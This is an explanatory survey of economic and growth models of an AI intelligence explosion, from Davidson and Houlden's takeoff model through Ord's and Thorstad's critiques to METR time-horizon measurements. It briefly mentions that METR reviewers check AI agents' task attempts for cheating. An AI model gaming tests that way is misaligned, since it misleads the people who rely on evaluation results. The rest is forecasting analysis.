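The initial speedup is how much faster software progress becomes when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast helps more, making progress 5.5 times as fast, because it doesn't cause researchers to duplicate each other's work. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times as fast. Small surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8,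 partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements by then.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits by first comparing AI with people. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 during a lifetime of learning. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, training would take about 10,000 times fewer calculations. AI might also learn much more efficiently than people. A human expert spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject, and evolution had to build a brain out of cells that communicate slowly. They guess that such advantages would improve efficiency by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. They regard this as their most uncertain input, and some of the gains they list may overlap.

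As software approaches its limits in the model, r falls steadily to zero. With the median inputs, r drops from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress slows from then on. A typical run therefore begins with a large jump in speed, followed by slight acceleration and a long slowdown.

The simulations gave about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with better chips and better software each contributing half. Since the chips are fixed, three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

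The feedback loop contributes little to the 60% figure. If full automation made software progress more than six times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the company would get more than three years of progress in one. The chosen range for the initial speedup is enough to make the chance of this about 60%. Acceleration matters more for the forecast of three years of progress in four months. At a constant pace, that would require an 18-fold speedup, which has about a 20% chance. In the simulations, the chance is roughly twice as high. Someone could therefore doubt that r is above 1 and still accept the main forecast, but they would have to reject most of it if they expected only a threefold speedup from automation.

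Davidson and Houlden tested two other versions of the model. In the first, the company has to train new models from scratch, so it uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This barely changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they used in this version.

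They conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The model gives roughly a 20% chance of a faster explosion than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The model also describes a company that never pauses to check whether its new systems are safe, though such pauses would slow progress.

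### A model built on research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the *AI 2027* team's earlier calculations with a single model of timelines and takeoff. It has three stages. The first ends when AI can do all of an AI company's coding. To estimate when that will happen, the model extrapolates the trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. The model then adjusts the trend for AI's help with research and for possible slowdowns in the growth of computing power and staff. In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher. The third covers what happens after AI has made human researchers unnecessary.

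In the AI Futures Project's model, as in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, experiments become the bottleneck once AI has taken over the coding, so further gains depend mostly on research taste. Progress then accelerates without extra chips if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity", although the model limits intelligence and doesn't end in infinite growth.

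The model's median estimate is that the loop does not accelerate by itself. If only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before, and only 17% of the new simulations speed up that much. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project now bases that estimate on how fast AI systems have moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other tasks.

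The loop is less likely to accelerate in the AI Futures Model than in Davidson and Houlden's model, where r starts above 1 in about 60% of cases. Takeoff can still be fast, because computing power keeps growing and can get a company to superintelligence even when its software loop is fading. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. His are higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

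Daniel Kokotajlo considers this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines. He thinks arguments about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs. The change since *AI 2027* supports him. In eight months, the team's central estimate went from a loop that speeds up to one that slows down, mostly because the team changed how it estimated a single quantity.

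### How long a generation takes

Ord accepts that AI could make AI research dangerously fast, but he objects to treating all accelerating growth as growth towards infinity in finite time. He writes the usual equation as dA/dt = k × A^s, where k is a constant. His paper calls this exponent r, but it is not the r used here for returns to research effort. In Jones's terms, s equals 1 + λ − β. In the worked example with r = 1.5, β is two-thirds and s is four-thirds. Both r and s exceed 1 when λ exceeds β.

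With this equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite, but this isn't true of every equation. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, A eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. Growth could take this form if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers increased. Ord admits that only a narrow range of such equations gives this result.

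The range becomes much wider if improvement happens in steps. An AI can't speed up research until people or other AIs have designed, trained and started using it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If this time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no vertical asymptote, however large the gains become.

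An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the chips they run on, so that each generation takes half as long as the last, which is fast enough. Generations lasting 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length has no limit. When generation times do shrink fast enough, the gain per generation can stay constant or even shrink, as long as the total gain has no limit.

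The worked example changes considerably if every generation takes four months. Suppose the first generation still doubles efficiency, and the gain from each later one depends on the current level of efficiency as it did at r = 1.5. The second generation then multiplies efficiency by 2.3, the third by 2.7 and the sixth by 6.6. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in about two years, compared with 17–18 months in the continuous version. Progress is by then about 3.5 times as fast as at the start, rather than ten times. The asymptote disappears and the acceleration is much weaker, but a thousandfold gain in two years would still be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense.

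Growth would be less extreme if later generations did not bring bigger gains. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation will improve AI by the same percentage and that generations will eventually stop getting shorter. Growth would then accelerate while AI was taking over from people and generations were still getting shorter, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Other loops are much longer. A new way of training models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

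Eth and Davidson answered part of this in 2025. They argued that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI companies might keep shortening them as progress accelerates. Ord agrees that this could work for a while but expects training times to reach a floor. Neither argument depends on the loop running forever, and Davidson and Houlden include a limit on software in their model. The practical disagreement is about how short a generation can become before that limit matters.

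Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar constraint with a separate model. He compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. If the ratio is above 1, improvements amplify one another, much as in Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. But adding chips or researchers can't make the amplification arbitrarily fast, because each gain has to wait for the next system. If the ratio is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement needs at least ten months to double.

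Burtsev also finds that a group of companies can cross the threshold even when none of them could alone. One company's discovery improves another's tools, and some of the gains flow back to the first. In this model, leaks between competitors can therefore start an industry-wide explosion. People arguing about local takeoff had earlier cited such leaks as a reason to expect no runaway winner.

It would be hard to tell from data whether such an explosion had begun. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. According to Ord, this looks like growth towards an asymptote if you assume the standard equation, but the same pattern could continue forever without one. Whether there is an asymptote depends on future growth, which nobody has observed yet. Burtsev adds that progress can be fast because companies are spending more, while a loop that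 does amplify itself may at first be too slow to notice. A steep benchmark trend therefore doesn't show that the condition in any of these models holds. Researchers would have to measure how much AI helps with research, how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, and how long each generation takes.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect these conditions to hold for long enough. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that this growth would follow.

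Thorstad illustrates how strong the assumption is with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks such a claim starts out so implausible that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Past growth isn't strong enough evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers extrapolated from past growth that world population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

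Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to flatten out too. Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. Chips are approaching physical limits, with some parts only about ten times as wide as an atom. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and other measures of performance. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972.

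The point that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it looks, because the growth models already include it. Thorstad cites Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip, as an example of falling research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so keeping up the pace required about 18 times as much research effort. That is just over four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5 in the model. Chips aren't AI software, and designing better ones doesn't automatically produce more chip designers. Still, the example shows that research can become much harder while its returns stay far above the threshold.

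His argument from performance depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds.

Thorstad's question about what is growing is harder to answer. Models of Jones's type track efficiency. Ord says they describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" and do not model the growth of intelligence itself. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. But he allows that AI with unlimited computing power might still do badly at tasks with no clean way to score the results. A company could then have a vast number of expert AI programmers but no AI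 that outperforms people in every area.

Thorstad is most persuasive about growth that continues through many rounds of improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing as evidence that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person couldn't. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software can improve by at least another factor of a million after full automation has a similar weakness, since it rests partly on guesses about how much better a learning system can be than a brain.

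Davidson and a co-author answered recent critics of the hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This reply has some force, because several of Thorstad's objections are compatible with a lot of acceleration. A bottleneck that limits AI research to ten times its present speed would rule out Bostrom's model, but a company could still make ten years of progress in one year.

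In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one critic questioned the step L = C × A, in which doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The critic argued that copies of an AI would share every blind spot, whereas human colleagues bring different training and ideas. Davidson's co-author asked the critic to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies could retrain and work on different problems, the co-author argued, while a company that hired more people instead would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would help almost in proportion to their number, but expected further copies to help less and less.

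The disagreement can be modelled by letting the effective workforce grow as (C × A)^γ, where γ = 1 means copies are as good as extra researchers and a lower γ means each additional copy adds less than the last. Progress accelerates only if γ × r is above 1. At r = 1.5, the loop speeds up if γ is above two-thirds and fades if it is below. At r = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, the threshold is about 0.83.

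## Estimates from historical data on diminishing returns and compute

Nobody can yet measure r, the returns to research effort, for fully automated AI research, so the published estimates come from software that people improved. Researchers compare how fast the software became more efficient with how fast the research effort on it grew.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI applied this method and more careful ones to several kinds of software. For image recognition, they measured effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to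 a given standard halved about every nine months. Simple division gave an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of publishing researchers doubled about every 13 months.

The simple method can go badly wrong when growth is uneven. For the open-source chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4, high enough for a self-improving loop to speed up. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. A statistical model that allowed for such jumps, fitted to 255 measurements, gave an r of only 0.83 (standard error 0.15), at which the loop would fade.

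For each of four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth. They started from a very vague assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that rate and the growth in the number of authors.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (2012–2022) | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
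| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error (2015–2019) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true (1997–2018) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints (1998–2018) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Every median is above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than image recognition but still have the highest r, because the number of people working on them grew very slowly. The efficiency figure for SAT solvers is also poorly supported, because Erdil and colleagues took it from a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years.

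The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, which are valid only if counting authors is the right way to measure effort. In a young field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of researchers in the wider area, so a narrow count gives a lower r than a broad one. The measure of efficiency matters just as much. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI study that found that the efficiency of image-recognition training doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If the number of authors also doubled every 13 months over that period, r would be about 0.8.

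More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25 for productivity across the whole American economy, using annual figures from 1948 to 2014. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that the data couldn't rule out research having no effect on productivity.

Their paper came out in May 2024, a year after Davidson's takeoff model and just before "Situational Awareness", so it can't have changed anyone's mind in 2023. But some of its data is older, including the OpenAI study from 2020 and the nine-month figure from 2022. Someone who tried this calculation for image recognition in 2021 would have had only the slower rate, which suggests that the feedback loop fades.

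### From image recognition to language models

Eth and Davidson estimated efficiency gains for language models because these seemed most likely to automate AI research. Epoch AI had found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a six-month doubling time for both training and running efficiency.

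They had no published r for language models, only a preliminary Epoch analysis suggesting that it was at least as high as for image recognition. They therefore took the image-recognition figure of 1.4 as their main guide and adjusted it by judgement. That figure leaves out methods that let a model think faster and improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools. They thought including these might double r, and that accounting for the entirely new things AI had learned to do might double it again. Their best guess was an r of about 1 to 4.

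Eth and Davidson then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past progress had taken place while computing power was growing quickly, and a software-only loop would have to run on a fixed number of chips. They thought acceleration was "at least decently likely" but said that nobody could be confident either way. The new range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, so it supports their uncertainty better than their view that acceleration was decently likely.

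A second set of estimates, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 essay "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields, according to Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues' projection, in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, corresponds to an r of about 1.65 if extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

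Eth and Davidson's paper appeared in March 2025 and the essay later that year. These estimates gave people a reason to keep taking the feedback loop seriously, but they don't explain why the idea returned, because it was already back in the debate before either piece was published.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Over the past decade, AI companies added both people and compute for experiments. If the added compute caused most of the progress, a much larger AI workforce on a fixed number of chips might achieve little.

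Eth and Davidson answered that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need, and that companies can learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, they expected AI researchers to choose experiments better and waste fewer of them. Research could also concentrate on prompts and tools, which take little computing power to test. But Eth and Davidson conceded that growth in computing power may have kept easy discoveries available, because researchers could look for algorithms that worked at scales nobody had tried before. If the number of chips stayed fixed, researchers would eventually run out of these easy discoveries.

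Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. They used a quantity from economics called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. Suppose that the two are equally important at first, and that the AI workforce then grows a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed:

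| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Growth in total research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

Davidson and Houlden's model assumed a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however large the workforce becomes. At 0.5 in this example, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double research effort. A software-only loop could then keep accelerating only if ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed team of people would also have produced accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

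They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.6, which would mean thinking replaces computing power easily.

The answer changed completely under the assumption that useful experiments must be close in size to frontier training runs, the ones that produce the most advanced models. These runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. The estimate of σ was then −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

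If this is right, two of Eth and Davidson's answers are much weaker. Better algorithms make the frontier run and the experiments more efficient by the same factor, so a company can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size would let it run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. To help sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

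The data are too poor to decide between these possibilities. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power any company had used for research in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is the quantity whose effect they wanted to estimate. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, their estimate of 2.6 fell to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

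Whitfill and Wu first published these results in July 2025 and describe them as the first empirical estimate of how well labour and computing power can replace each other in frontier AI research. So in 2023 and 2024, both the people who returned to fast scenarios and those who rejected them because of the compute objection had to judge that objection without such an estimate.

### Algorithms that only work at scale

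Computing power may also limit how much a company gains from algorithms it has already discovered. "On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI" (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) makes this case. According to the summary in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the efficiency of pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies had stopped increasing their computing power, much of the measured progress might not have appeared.

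In most models of the software loop, making algorithms ten times better has the same effect as using ten times as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues accept that Gundlach's findings refute this assumption. In their extreme example, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. Automated researchers might quickly discover much better algorithms, but AI would stop improving until their company got more chips.

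They also suggest in reply that companies may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. An AI told to improve itself on existing chips might search for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but if research under fixed computing power would take a different direction, past rates of progress are a poor guide to how fast it would go.

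### A condition with three terms

In September 2026, nine researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, most of them economists, combined the evidence on returns, computing power and AI's help with research in a single test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human staff and computing power stay fixed. They use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time.

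In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They describe each step by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which the result rises when the input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

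The return to research corresponds to r, but with a broader measure of effort that includes human staff and the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers, with each input weighted by its share of spending. If AI can do the thinking but experiments limit progress, research effort will respond only slightly to gains in AI capability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, following Epoch's estimate for pretraining. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They therefore assume that research effort has also tripled annually, which gives a return of 1. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's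 research and development compute in 2024, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed 75%.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Tripling training compute raises the score by about seven points. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same, the assumption that Gundlach's results call into question. The corresponding elasticity is 6.5.

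They have almost no direct evidence on how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be. With a return of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds seven points, which at that rate roughly triples research effort, just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next improvements.

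For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this requirement, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain since Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

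The calculation depends on productivity reports from 2026, so nobody could have done it when the intelligence explosion returned to the debate. It also gives the fast view limited support, because the loop falls short of an explosion even with a generous estimate of how much AI helps.

### How fragile the comparison is

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and using each in turn, with research effort still tripling every year, gives very different thresholds:

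| Annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Required productivity gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate for all stages) | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, and the conclusion would reverse. But updating the rate of progress without also updating the growth in research effort would be misleading. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has also been growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises again.

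The 9% figure probably overstates the average gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold estimate "very likely to be an overestimate", and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. The survey also asked about the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. Suppose staff account for a third of research costs, roughly salaries' share in one estimate of the cost of training frontier models. If their work can partly replace computing power, with a σ of 1, making them four times as productive would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per index point.

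On the other hand, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 19% per point. Progress could then already be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, but they have no measurements of how quickly.

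Another method they describe suggests that the threshold is still some way off. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a number that measures how much a better model can substitute for running more copies. They estimate that number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on 2023 work that they consider out of date. With those values, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. They don't know the actual share but think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

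The calibration leaves out the loop at the centre of the growth models described earlier, in which more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the calibration, AI helps research only by becoming more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add the missing loop in an appendix and find that it could push progress past the threshold even when the capability loop alone would not. They think the added loop is weak for now, because in one METR experiment AI agents soon stopped finding improvements when given more money to spend on a research task.

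These errors don't all push in the same direction, and several are large enough to close the gap between 9% and 15% or make it several times wider. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is already self-sustaining. It is more useful for identifying what AI companies would need to publish, such as how they divide their research spending and how much more their researchers achieve with each new model.

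### What passing the test would mean

Even if AI progress passed the test, the acceleration might not last, because AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at others. Suppose two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall by only half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

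The acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The loop requires AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and the results of that work are often easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI research could then speed up dramatically with little effect on world output, contrary to what Christiano expected.

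Failing the test wouldn't guarantee slow progress either, because the test holds computing power fixed. More capable AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so together they could produce acceleration even if software alone could not. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. An acceleration that depended on those loops would need AI to earn money or attract investors along the way, which is closer to the slow takeoff that Christiano described.

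## Experiments on how well AI does research work

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much a better model speeds up AI research, but controlled tests provide some. Researchers can give the same tasks to human experts and to AI agents, which use software tools and work through many steps on their own. Researchers can also compare how quickly people work with and without AI.

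RE-Bench, published by METR in 2024, was an early experiment that compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts came out slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, split across several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents started quickly but made poor use of extra time, which is a serious weakness in research projects that last for months.

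### How a time horizon is fitted

METR later made task length its main measure of ability. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model can do it. Agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors first attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Time Horizon 1.1, the set in use for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

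METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people need:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours, and the chance of success reaches 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes, so b is roughly 0.6. On this curve, the model would complete a third of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 20 seconds or less, though the curve is unreliable that far out. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

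A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

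### The trend to 2026

METR's first measurements showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In a January update, METR (2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour and GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, gives these figures for later models:

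| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
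| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Since 2023 the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. These figures reflect a correction METR made in March 2026 to fix a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Before the correction, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours.

The 80% horizons are roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, and they can rank the models differently. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon. The results also depend on the tasks used. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on METR's earlier task set. On the newer set, that figure nearly doubled while the 50% horizon hardly changed.

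When METR compared curves for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. An exponential has a steady doubling time, so this fit is not evidence of an intelligence explosion. The shortening of the doubling time from seven months to about four is better evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI's help with research caused it.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed through this easier range, so it probably overstates how much AI improved. The later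 rise to 12 hours is not inflated in this way.

METR's human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could change too if METR's best contractors tended to work on the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

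### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, so an agent that goes from always failing to always passing one of them raises its success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. METR had already called the task set nearly saturated in a February progress report (METR, 2026), meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it.

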